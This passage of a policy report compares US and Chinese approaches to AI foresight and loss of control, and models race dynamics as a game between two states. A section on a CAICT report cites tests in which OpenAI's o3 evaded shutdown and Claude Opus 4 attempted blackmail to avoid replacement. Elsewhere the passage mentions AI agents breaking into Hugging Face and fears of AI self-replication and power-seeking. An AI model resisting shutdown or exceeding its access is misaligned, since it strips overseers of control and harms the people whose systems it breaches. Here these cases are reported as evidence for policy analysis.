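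The first meeting did not discuss new laws. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) describes a task force trying to make companies behave responsibly under current law. The administration also relies on a voluntary accord that the heads of six companies signed in September, promising stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and oversight by their boards.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, predicts that AI companies will form a body to regulate themselves. If nobody else has a say, Nguyen expects them to measure three things: whether AI can develop itself, how much it could help with cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and how controllable it is. He thinks this is too narrow and that security officials would care more about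 leaks of secrets. If he is right, the companies may give more weight to loss of control than the officials who supervise them do.

### The Action Plan and the president's condition

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), titled "Winning the Race", calls for faster innovation, more infrastructure and American leadership abroad. The foreign policy headings Chiang lists include exporting American AI to allies, countering Chinese influence in international bodies and tightening controls on chip exports. The plan also directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. Four weeks later, Gabbard withheld the draft of *Global Trends*, and climate change was the suspected reason.

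In one passage on control, the plan's drafters acknowledged that even developers poorly understand how the most advanced systems work, and proposed a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency. Such research could help prevent loss of control, but the drafters justified it by the difficulty of using unpredictable systems in defence and other work where lives are at stake, and did not discuss systems that evade their operators. The plan, which has fewer than 30 pages, therefore scores 0. On the cost test it clearly favours competitiveness.

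Two directives in June 2026 were more cautious, according to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026). The first, an executive order on AI security, still promises "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026), but it also sets up a voluntary framework for developers. Under this framework, the National Security Agency will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, according to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. The second directive, on military and intelligence uses, orders faster adoption but requires systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). This wording alone scores 0, because commanders need weapons that obey them whether or not anyone fears a rogue AI.

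Trump's statements that autumn varied in tone. In mid-September the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". About a week later he talked about having the Justice Department watch the industry, and by the end of the month he had turned to the voluntary accord. On 29 September he also ordered officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). A search of American documents for "super intelligence" will now find references to ordinary chatbots as well as to the superhuman systems that worried participants in the Canadian workshop.

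In early November he came close to answering the cost test directly. Reuters reported that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, which implied that he would accept some loss of competitiveness. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

### Whether the closure changed the strategy

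Gabbard closed the group after the Action Plan came out, so the closure can't have shaped the plan. The administration had chosen its direction earlier still. Trump revoked Biden's order on safe AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to notes to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Some of the plan's content was older than the administration. A House of Representatives task force on AI, led by a Republican and a Democrat, had made 89 recommendations in December 2024. Many of them match the plan, according to the House Science Committee (2026), including those on computing power for researchers and on testing models.

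Withholding the 2025 edition of *Global Trends* probably did little to change the AI plan. The report normally appears in the first months of a presidency, so officials could have read it while they were writing the plan. The draft may also have said much more about loss of control than the 2021 edition, since it was written after ChatGPT came out. But an administration that rejected the draft for contradicting its priorities would hardly have changed those priorities because of it. And if the new edition had treated AI much as the 2021 edition did, it would have supported a plan about winning a race.

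The events of 2026 are also hard to blame on the closure. Officials paid more attention to dangerous AI after the group closed. By the autumn, much of this attention seems to have been a response to incidents, including those in which OpenAI's systems compromised the technology company Hugging Face and other organisations. The group's absence may help explain why the government responded to one incident at a time, but government leaders' preference for near-term work could have caused both the closure and this short-term approach.

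The stronger argument for the Strategic Futures Group is that its staff might have gone on to write a much more definite account of loss of control, as GO-Science did between its 2023 and 2026 scenarios. The group had similar freedom to describe unwelcome futures, a longer horizon and access to secret intelligence, but by 2021 it had written only two words about runaway AI.

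## China: planning institutes, AI development and AI risk

China's government uses foresight as a regular step in writing its science plans, whereas Washington closed its long-range forecasting office. The practice goes back to 1956, when more than a thousand scientists helped choose priorities for a twelve-year science plan. *Foresight for Policy Making* (Mu, 2023) likens the method to a Delphi survey. Consultation then lapsed. In the 1980s, according to *History of S&T Foresight in China* (Yuan, 2022), the government gave up "blind and arrogant planning" and made forecasting an important task of the national science commission.

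### Foresight as a step in planning

Yuan works at the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development (CASTED), a research institute under the Ministry of Science and Technology that helps run the national foresight exercises. There have been six since the 1980s, each meant to inform a particular science plan. The number of technologies that experts assessed grew from 61 in the round of 1992 to 1995 to 220 in the third round, 794 in the fourth and 2,035 in the fifth, which ended in 2015. The sixth began in 2018 and fed into the fourteenth five-year plan, for 2021 to 2025.

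The science ministry chaired the group that steered the sixth round. Senior officials from ten other ministries and commissions sat on it, including those for finance, industry and economic planning, along with the national academies of sciences and engineering. British departments can ignore GO-Science's scenarios without consequence, but a Chinese ministry that helped steer the exercise would find it harder to ignore the results. It is therefore more plausible that foresight influences policy in China than in most of the other countries, although the account of how each round served a plan comes from the institute that carries out the rounds.

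The arrangement also limits the experts to choosing technologies for the state to back, so the results have no obvious place for dangers, much as in Japan's survey. CASTED wanted the sixth round to look beyond economic efficiency and consider society's problems, but the round was still meant to address them with a list of key technologies.

### Four institutes

| Institute | Serves | Main work | Approach to AI |
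|---|---|---|---|
| CASTED | Science ministry | National foresight and research on science policy | A technology to plan for, and a tool for foresight |
| Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC) | Science ministry | Collecting and analysing scientific literature | A field in which to measure Chinese research |
| Chinese Academy of Engineering | State Council, China's cabinet | Strategic studies by eminent engineers | Research directions for the country |
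| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Industry ministry | Research, testing and industry standards | Risks that companies need to manage |

CASTED's foresight unit dealt with "foresight and statistics" in 2022 and with "planning and foresight" by 2025. In a talk that November, *Navigating Expert-AI Synergy in Technology Foresight*, Yuan (2025) counted 46 conference abstracts about foresight, of which 18 mentioned AI. Most of the 18 were about how AI could be used in foresight, including the challenges of using it there, which is a much narrower subject than AI's possible effects on society.

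ISTIC counts and compares scientific output. Ministers can use its figures to see where China trails the United States, but not to judge whether an AI system is safe.

The engineering academy works through commissioned studies, including a foresight project that the country's natural science foundation also funded. *Technology Foresight on China's Engineering Science and Technology to 2035* (2017), an article from that project, defines foresight partly by its use in "major planning projects".

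Of the four, CAICT is the least like a foresight office and has written the most about AI risk. It tests models, drafts standards and works closely with the companies that must follow them.

### From "AI 2.0" to the 2017 plan

In 2015 the engineering academy began a study of AI under Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former leader of the academy. Pan published the study's main ideas in the academy's journal *Engineering* in 2016. He argued that after sixty years AI was entering a new stage, "AI 2.0", and recommended research on five themes: AI based on big data; "cross-media" intelligence, which combines text, images and sound; the collective intelligence of crowds or swarms; the combination of human and machine intelligence; and autonomous systems.

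The State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the drafters wrote that AI had entered a new stage "after sixty years of evolution" and named the same five themes as its focus. Foreign strategies did not usually divide the field this way, so the shared wording is good evidence of influence. It is stronger than any evidence linking a foresight exercise to an AI strategy in the other five countries.

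It is less clear how far the academy counts as an outside source. The science ministry led the drafting by most accounts, and engineers from the academy took part. Pan later chaired the plan's advisory committee. The study may have been closer to a first draft of the plan than to independent advice. Officials were also responding to a boom that had already started. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes a surge of investment and showmanship by Chinese technology companies while officials paid more attention.

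The drafters set targets for three dates:

| Year | Position in the world | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the leading countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI's security |
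| 2030 | The main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws and ethical norms |

The plan opens with China's wish for a "first-mover advantage" and calls AI "a new focus of international competition". It then lists problems AI might cause, including lost jobs, breaches of privacy and threats to social stability, and promises "safe, reliable, and controllable development". A later section provides for a system to supervise AI and give early warning of threats. The system is to focus on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

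The plan comes closer to loss of control where the drafters say they want China to study problems common to all countries, "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". In Marxist writing, alienation can mean that something people have made comes to dominate them, which would fairly describe a machine that escapes its makers. The phrase could also refer to technology estranging people from one another. The plan therefore scores 0 on the scale for loss of control, or 1 on a generous reading. Like the American "runaway AI", "robot alienation" is two words in a long document. On the cost test, the plan clearly favours competitiveness, since the drafters want to prevent risks "while vigorously developing AI" and mention no risk that would justify developing it more slowly.

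### What *anquan* and "controllable" can mean

*Anquan* can mean either safety or security, so translators have to decide each time which one the drafters meant. The word appears twice in the title of a national standard on chatbots and similar services. CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), renders it once as part of "cybersecurity" and once as "safety".

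The fifteenth five-year plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, has a sentence about managing AI risk throughout a system's life. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from a legal project, includes the phrase "security monitoring" in this sentence. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an analysis in the newsletter AI Safety in China, translates the same words as "safety monitoring". The first suggests watching for intruders, and the second suggests watching for faults. Both translations are correct, so a reader who saw only one would be too confident about what the government intends.

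"Controllable" (*kekong*) is just as ambiguous. The five-year plan calls for an "independent, controllable" supply of hardware and software, meaning one that foreign governments cannot cut off. The 2017 plan's phrase "secure and controllable" can also have that sense. A promise of controllable AI might therefore refer to systems that obey their operators, industries that do not depend on the United States, or technology that the state can supervise.

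*Shikong* ("out of control") is more specific, but its meaning still depends on what is out of control. In the English text of China's main safety framework, "loss of control" appears in a warning that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so the passage is about misuse.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

On 9 September 2024, the standards committee TC260 published the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, data and AI and polices online content. The framework is guidance, not law. In the official English text, the committee says the framework is meant to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping proposed in October 2023, and to encourage governments, companies and others to work together on AI safety. According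 to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the first version already mentioned self-aware AI beyond human control as an extreme possibility.

The second version came out a year later, on 15 September 2025. China's computer emergency response centre organised the work, with contributions from many of the country's leading AI laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. The drafters explained that AI had advanced faster than they expected, especially through reasoning models and cheap open-source models.

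The drafters made loss of control much more prominent. In the central passage, quoted by Jiang (2025) in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a report for the state newspaper China Daily, they said they could not rule out that AI might one day make a sudden leap in intelligence, obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so risk "vying with humanity for control". They also added a governance principle on preventing loss of control and an appendix on trustworthy AI that puts human control first. They wanted people to keep the final decision at critical stages and developers to build in "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

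The framework also now grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. A system's grade depends on how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Regulators in fields such as finance or medicine could adapt the grades to their own rules. A very capable model could therefore get a high grade before it had harmed anyone, which would suit the risk of losing control of AI better than a scheme based on past accidents.

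The passage on AI seeking power scores 2 on the scale because the drafters explain how loss of control could happen. A more generous reader would give the framework 4 because it includes a specific measure for developers, circuit breakers. The lower score seems fairer, since no public body has to check for circuit breakers and developers can leave them out without breaking a rule. Loss of control is also only one of nearly thirty risks in the document.

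### The fifteenth five-year plan

The five-year plan has far more authority than the framework, since ministries and provinces must organise their work and budgets around it. It is also much vaguer about AI risk. It promises better AI laws, stronger registration of algorithms and assessments of their safety or security, and a system for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The only dangers named in that passage are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. As the newsletter AI Safety in China points out, a five-year document may do better to set up general mechanisms than to list risks. But although the plan runs to more than 160 pages in translation, its chapters on AI do not address systems that people cannot stop, so it scores 0.

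The drafters mainly want AI used throughout the economy. They promise "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). They also call for exploring paths towards *tongyong rengong zhineng*. EUCLERA translates this as "general AI" and the newsletter as "AGI", while warning that the Chinese term does not always suggest the human-level machine that English readers imagine. Like South Korea's drafters, China's do not discuss how people would control such a system.

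Some people at the legislative session that approved the plan were more explicit. The industry minister told reporters that AI must "remain under the control of people". Qi Xiangdong, a member of the political advisory body that meets alongside the legislature, warned that increasingly capable systems could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. Qi chairs a cybersecurity company that would benefit if the government took the warning seriously.

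### CAICT and the models that refused to shut down

CAICT's *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (January 2026) describes loss of control in more detail than the framework does. It warns that *jishu shikong*, "technology running out of control", is a systemic problem that ordinary security methods cannot handle because nobody knows the limits of what large models can do. It cites an experiment by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model avoided being shut down in 7 of 100 trials even though the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. It also cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the people about to replace it in 84 per cent of runs.

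These figures are American. CAICT's own laboratory measured hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, and found it in more than 10 per cent of answers from language models and more than 30 per cent from models that also handle images or sound. Chinese companies have more immediate commercial reasons to reduce hallucination than to test for resistance to shutdown, and the institute's work is closely tied to theirs. Even so, the report recommends several tests for deception, including one in which testers confuse a model about whether it is being tested or in real use.

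The report, which is over 40 pages long, scores 3 because it includes measurements of the danger. A strict reader might give it 2, since other people took the measurements. The front matter has a copyright notice but no disclaimer like those in the British and Canadian reports, so a foreigner will find it harder to tell how far CAICT's researchers speak for the industry ministry.

The paper justifies safety mainly by its benefits to industry. It argues that unsolved safety problems are holding back the gains from AI, and that good governance guarantees those gains instead of obstructing them. It also mentions preventing systemic risk, a reason that would pass the cost test, but never considers what should happen if a safety measure reduced the gains. The result is "unclear", leaning towards competitiveness.

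They also see, and welcome, a worldwide shift in focus from broad risks to the practical problems of industry. One piece of their evidence is the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute. At least one influential Chinese institute interpreted the new name as a move away from large, general dangers, although British officials kept loss of control in the institute's work.

### Three ways to read the safety language

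Some analysts think the Chinese concern about loss of control is sincere. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, treats the second framework as useful evidence of how China's technical experts and policy advisers think. The framework's detail supports this view, since officials who only wanted to sound responsible would have had little need for a grading system or rules on rolling back faulty versions. Chinese scholars read it similarly, and Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing, counted the attention to extreme risks among the most important changes. Such commentaries are weaker evidence than they appear, because they tend to explain and promote official policy. One that Jiang quotes, by a researcher at a Shanghai AI laboratory, appeared on the Cyberspace Administration's own website.

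A more sceptical reading is that *anquan* mostly means the security of the Communist Party's rule. The five-year plan puts political security at the top of the national security agenda and defines it as protecting state power, the political system and ideology. The drafters want AI to help with monitoring and policing. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports that they are calling for safe AI in government as officials increasingly use AI for social control and security. In the 2017 plan, the drafters hoped that AI would help the state "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" to keep society stable.

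China's binding AI rules support this reading more than its guidance does. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main motive for these rules has been control over politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. TC260's 2024 requirements for chatbots, which the national standard later replaced, listed breaches of "core socialist values" first among 31 risks. When TC260 began turning the first framework into detailed standards, rules for labelling AI-generated content were among the first to take effect. These labels help people recognise deepfakes and help censors trace who made the content.

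But censorship does not explain the passages about AI copying itself and seeking power. The two concerns are also compatible. Sheehan and Singer observe that a system that escaped human control would also escape the Party's. A government obsessed with control therefore has its own reason to fear such a system.

The third reading is that the language is meant for foreign readers. The framework implements a diplomatic initiative, and both versions came with an official English translation. Hong described the second as offering the world a "China solution". The five-year plan supports a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China published an action plan on global AI governance in 2025. If officials wanted other governments to see China as the responsible power while Washington talked about winning a race, a document about human survival would help.

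The circumstances of the second release count against the diplomatic reading. The Cyberspace Administration launched the framework during a domestic cybersecurity week, although world leaders were about to meet at the United Nations, where China instead promoted a plan to help other countries use AI. The first framework had already led to Chinese standards, and ten days after releasing the second, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the second framework is mainly for a domestic audience. The diplomatic reading explains the translations and some of the phrasing, but not the measures.

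### What the tests add

Unexpectedly, the Chinese government keeps a measure that makes its companies less competitive. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must pass an assessment and register with the authorities before launch, a delay that their American competitors do not face. But the main purpose of these rules has been to control content. The government has shown that it will sacrifice some competitiveness for the sake of *anquan*, but not yet to prevent loss of control over AI. Even that sacrifice may be smaller than it looks, because CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the national standard while companies are competing so fiercely.

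| Document | Status | Loss of control | Cost test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan (2017) | Government plan | 0, perhaps 1 | Favours competitiveness |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Non-binding guidance | 2, perhaps 4 | Unclear |
| CAICT report (January 2026) | Institute's research | 3, perhaps 2 | Unclear, leaning towards competitiveness |
| Fifteenth five-year plan (March 2026) | Government plan | 0 | Unclear, leaning towards competitiveness |

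The framework's result is unclear. Its drafters fear for human survival, and that fear would justify almost any sacrifice, but they don't say that anyone should delay or give up an AI system because of it. Sheehan and Singer think China's leaders hope that flexible standards and tests will protect people without slowing development, but that in practice the leaders still put development first.

A binding rule that does not help censorship would be the best evidence that the concern about loss of control is real. For example, TC260 could require developers to test whether a model can copy itself or resist shutdown, and to withhold any model that can. The risk-grading standard is a likely place for such a rule, because the framework it implements already counts a system's intelligence as a source of risk. If the final grades depend mainly on the number of users and the sensitivity of the content,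 the sceptical reading will look stronger.

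## What the different framings mean for international coordination

The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", while a standards committee in Beijing warned that AI might one day compete with people for control. The two governments nonetheless began talks on AI risks in 2026. How far such talks can go depends on race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to move faster and take less care because each expects the others to do the same.

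In theory, foresight could ease that pressure. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Foresight shapes what a government takes the problem to be.
2. A government that sees AI mainly as a matter of competitiveness will see restraint as a loss.
3. Governments that all fear losing control of AI have a common interest in preventing it.
4. Shared foresight would therefore make it easier for governments to coordinate.

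### Scenarios or accidents

China offers the best evidence that foresight can shape how a government defines a problem, since themes from an engineering academy's study reappeared in the 2017 AI plan. But that study was about what to build. On AI risks, accidents seem to have influenced governments more than scenarios have. The US government closed its long-range forecasting office in August 2025. AI agents then broke into the systems of real organisations, and in September 2026 the US agreed to hold regular talks with China on AI risks.

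The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, reached a similar view after writing ten scenarios of its own. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* suggests that serious international cooperation may become feasible only after incidents bad enough to force political leaders to act.

Foresight can still affect how officials interpret an accident. An official who had read about rogue agents in GO-Science's scenarios might recognise a break-in by an AI agent as an early, partial loss of control, while an official who had not might treat it as cybercrime and respond by requiring better passwords. So the premise probably holds in a weaker form, where events put the danger on the agenda and foresight helps to explain it.

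### Two states and one choice

An invented example shows what a shared fear would have to achieve. Two states with advanced AI companies must each decide whether to pace development or race. Pacing means going slowly enough to test and correct each model before building a stronger one. Each state gets a result in arbitrary units:

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Both pace | 3 each |
| Both race | 2 − pL each |
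| One races | 4 − qL for the racer, 1 − qL for the other |

L is the loss each state would suffer in a catastrophe, such as a system that escapes its operators and does damage in both countries. The chance of a catastrophe is q if one state races and p if both do. For simplicity, there is no risk if both pace. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives the expected loss, so a 2 per cent chance of losing 20 counts as 0.4. The state that takes the lead gets 4 and the state that falls behind gets 1, but both bear the expected loss because the racer's system could harm either of them.

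Suppose that L is 20. The table gives one state's results under a low and a high estimate of the danger.

| One state's choice | The other's choice | Low estimate (q = 0.02, p = 0.03) | High estimate (q = 0.08, p = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Pace | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Pace | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Pace | Race | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Race | Race | 1.4 | 0 |

Under the low estimate, racing is always better for each state. It brings 3.6 instead of 3 if the other state paces, and 1.4 instead of 0.6 if the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 1.4 each, less than half the 3 each would get if both paced.

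Under the high estimate, the best choice depends on the other state. If the rival paces, a state does better to pace too, with a payoff of 3 rather than 2.4. If the rival races, the state does better to race, with a payoff of 0 rather than −0.6. Pacing alone would cut the chance of catastrophe only from 10 to 8 per cent, which is worth 0.4 points, less than the 1 point the state would lose by falling behind. This is an assurance game, in which each state would hold back if it were sure that the other would.

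If only one government holds a high estimate of AI risk, the other will race regardless, and the worried government, knowing this, will race too. Both race as they would if neither were worried, although one expects the race to end badly. An excellent foresight office in one country therefore can't stop the race by itself.

Even if both governments hold the high estimate, each needs to know that the other does. A state should pace only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to pace. At exactly 50 per cent, pacing and racing both have an average payoff of 1.2.

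The numbers are made up, but the thresholds show what the argument depends on. With a loss of 20, pacing is the best reply to pacing once q is above 0.05. It is the best reply to racing only if p exceeds q by more than 0.05, so a state's own restraint must make a large difference to the danger. A state that believes the danger is almost as great when only its rival races has little reason to hold back.

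Real governments also choose more than once. Under the low estimate, a state that breaks an agreement to pace gains 0.6 in that round. If the other state then races from then on, the state that cheated loses 1.6 in every later round. Two unworried governments could therefore keep to an agreement out of self-interest, but only if each could detect the other's cheating and a lead gained in one round did not settle the contest. People who expect superintelligence to give its owner permanent dominance think such a lead would settle it.

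### Why restraint can look like a loss

A competitiveness frame raises the reward for leading in the example. If ministers believe that the first state to build very capable AI will capture whole industries, they might value a lone lead at 6 instead of 4. Racing alone then brings 4.4 even under the high estimate, compared with 3 from pacing together. The prisoner's dilemma returns, and a government that accepts the high estimate can still prefer to race.

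Trade can also encourage pacing, however. Suppose foreign customers refuse to buy from a state that skips safety tests, so that its lone lead is worth only 3.2. Under the low estimate, racing alone would then bring 2.8, less than pacing together. Each government would have a reason to pace as long as the other does, even though neither has become more afraid. Commercial aviation is somewhat similar, in that rival manufacturers accept common airworthiness rules partly because a crash frightens passengers whoever built the aircraft.

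South Korea's plan for test methods compatible with other countries' rules and Japan's hope of selling trustworthy AI both fit this pattern. If every country wanted to export AI, governments might therefore agree on quite a lot of testing without ever discussing loss of control.

Trade is a good basis for common standards on ordinary reliability but a poor one for slowing frontier AI development, because customers reward the kinds of safety they can see. They will notice a model that invents facts or leaks data long before they notice one that behaves well only during tests. Companies also use their most capable models internally before selling them, and some may never go on sale, so customers have the least contact with the systems most likely to escape control.

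Governments that want to win the AI race sometimes restrain their own companies. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures limited who could use finished models but did not directly limit how fast the companies could build new ones. National security concerns were enough to bring about limits on access, but they might be a reason not to slow development.

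### When fear speeds up a race

The premise about a common interest is the weakest of the three, because governments may fear AI for different reasons. A government may fear that any very capable system, including its own, could escape control, or it may mainly fear what a rival's system would do.

The second fear has often driven arms races. In 1939, physicists urged President Roosevelt to take an interest in atomic weapons largely because they feared a German bomb. Some participants in the Canadian workshop on AI and national security similarly feared a Chinese superintelligence. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the related argument that keeping America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

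To include this fear in the example, suppose that each government puts the chance of catastrophe at 3 per cent if it races alone, because it trusts its own engineers, and at 12 per cent if the rival races alone. The chance if both race is still 10 per cent. If the rival paces, racing brings 3.4 and pacing brings 3. If the rival races, racing brings 0 and pacing brings −1.4. Racing is again better whatever the rival does, even though both governments are frightened.

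A foresight exercise could create a common interest only if it persuaded each government that its own laboratories could lose control of their AI systems. Many official documents are badly suited to that, including the American intelligence agencies' annual threat report, with its chapters on adversaries. A joint exercise would do more good if each delegation had to write a scenario in which its own country's system caused a disaster.

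### Agreement without trust

Shared foresight can also fail when governments agree about the danger but doubt each other's promises. In the example, 40 per cent confidence that the rival will pace is too low, but 60 per cent is enough.

Verification would raise that confidence, and CFG considers the lack of it a fundamental barrier to agreement. Satellites can find large data centres but cannot show whether the computers inside are training a harmless language model or something with military uses, because the important work is in the software. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task in this respect because they can look for particular facilities and materials.

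Sharing estimates could backfire. If a worried government learned from a joint exercise that its rival was relaxed about the danger, it would lose its reason to pace its AI development. From its own point of view, that would be better than pacing in the mistaken belief that its rival was also worried, but it would not be coordination. The conclusion may also have cause and effect the wrong way round, since governments that already trust each other are the most likely to write reports together.

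### Shared work and its participants

Governments have built several joint efforts on AI since 2023. Hardly any of them includes both leading states on equal terms.

| Effort | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Backed the first edition but not the second | Nominated an adviser |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Founding member | Not a member |
| AI summits | Signed the declarations at Bletchley Park and New Delhi, refused in Paris | Signed all three |
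| OECD work on AI futures | Member of the OECD | Not a member |
| United Nations panel | Voted against its membership | Voted in favour |
| China's global action plan | Not a participant | Proposed it |
| Singapore's research priorities | Researchers take part | Researchers take part |

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a shared official account of the danger. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit, and Yoshua Bengio chairs the group of more than 100 experts who write it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The 2026 edition came out in February 2026. Its account of loss of control would score 3 on the scale used here because it gives conditions and laboratory evidence. Like most foresight staff, the experts recommend no policies. They mainly assess present evidence, so the report could more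 easily supply the p and q of the example than describe several possible futures.

The network of safety institutes has done the most practical work. Its ten founding members in 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their staff have tested models together, including AI agents, to find out why two institutes can get different results from the same model. In December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". Any agreement between rivals would need common measurements, but the network has developed them without China, one of the two main rivals.

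Governments have found it easier to agree at the summits as they have asked less of each other. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which earns a score of 1. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. In Paris in February 2025, at the renamed "AI Action Summit", Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026), a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, attributes the British refusal to fear of overregulation. The British government said at the time that the text lacked clarity on global governance and did too little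 on national security. In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China both endorsed a declaration, but it was mostly about access to AI and its use for development.

The OECD's foresight work is the most explicit about race dynamics. *AI's potential futures*, which presents the work of its expert group, lists competitive races among ten major risks and warns that companies and countries may choose speed over safety. It proposes that governments set global safety standards together. The list also includes misaligned objectives, illustrated by a hiring tool that repeats past discrimination. An employer could switch that tool off, though the OECD adds that more autonomous systems might bring "possible catastrophic consequences". Of the six countries compared here, only China is outside the OECD, and it would have to accept standards that it had no part in writing.

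Nearly every country belongs to the United Nations, whose General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve as individuals, and the other is an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to hold its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The resolution that created the two bodies limits them to non-military uses of AI, so they can discuss many of its social harms but not the military rivalry that drives much of the AI race.

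China announced its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan. Its 13 points include more computing infrastructure for poorer countries, common technical standards, shared information about AI threats, and support for the United Nations bodies. The safety section covers testing, graded risks and preventing misuse, but doesn't describe systems that escape control. The plan therefore scores 0, lower than the domestic safety framework China published two months later. It appeals to developing countries by offering access to technology, which suits governments whose own strategies are mainly about development. Washington is unlikely to join a scheme that could make Beijing the centre of AI diplomacy.

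Singapore has found a way round some of these divisions by inviting researchers instead of governments. At a conference in April 2025, scientists from American and Chinese institutions agreed on research priorities for AI safety, and a second edition followed in 2026. Researchers can agree that the world needs better ways to test for deception without conceding anything on behalf of their states. The method's weakness is that they cannot commit anyone to follow the priorities. Heijmans and colleagues credit Singapore with seeking consensus abroad and strongly emphasising safety and standards at home, with limited resources.

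### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. AI was a minor subject at first. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that neither side's account of the May meeting explicitly mentioned their technological rivalry. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) called the trade boards set up that month "a management device" that left out AI and advanced chips. A more hopeful commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai argued that the meeting had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

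The two governments reached a more definite agreement at the September summit, to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. The governments also use different names for the subject. The White House said both had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the official Chinese text, printed with the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

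By November, Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how each side tests advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods could help, since each side needs some idea of how the other judges danger. But it could also teach a rival how to build better models, so officials will probably share less than the announcement suggests.

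In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi's concern at the September talks had been narrower, at least in part. According to China's account of those talks, quoted in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026), he proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

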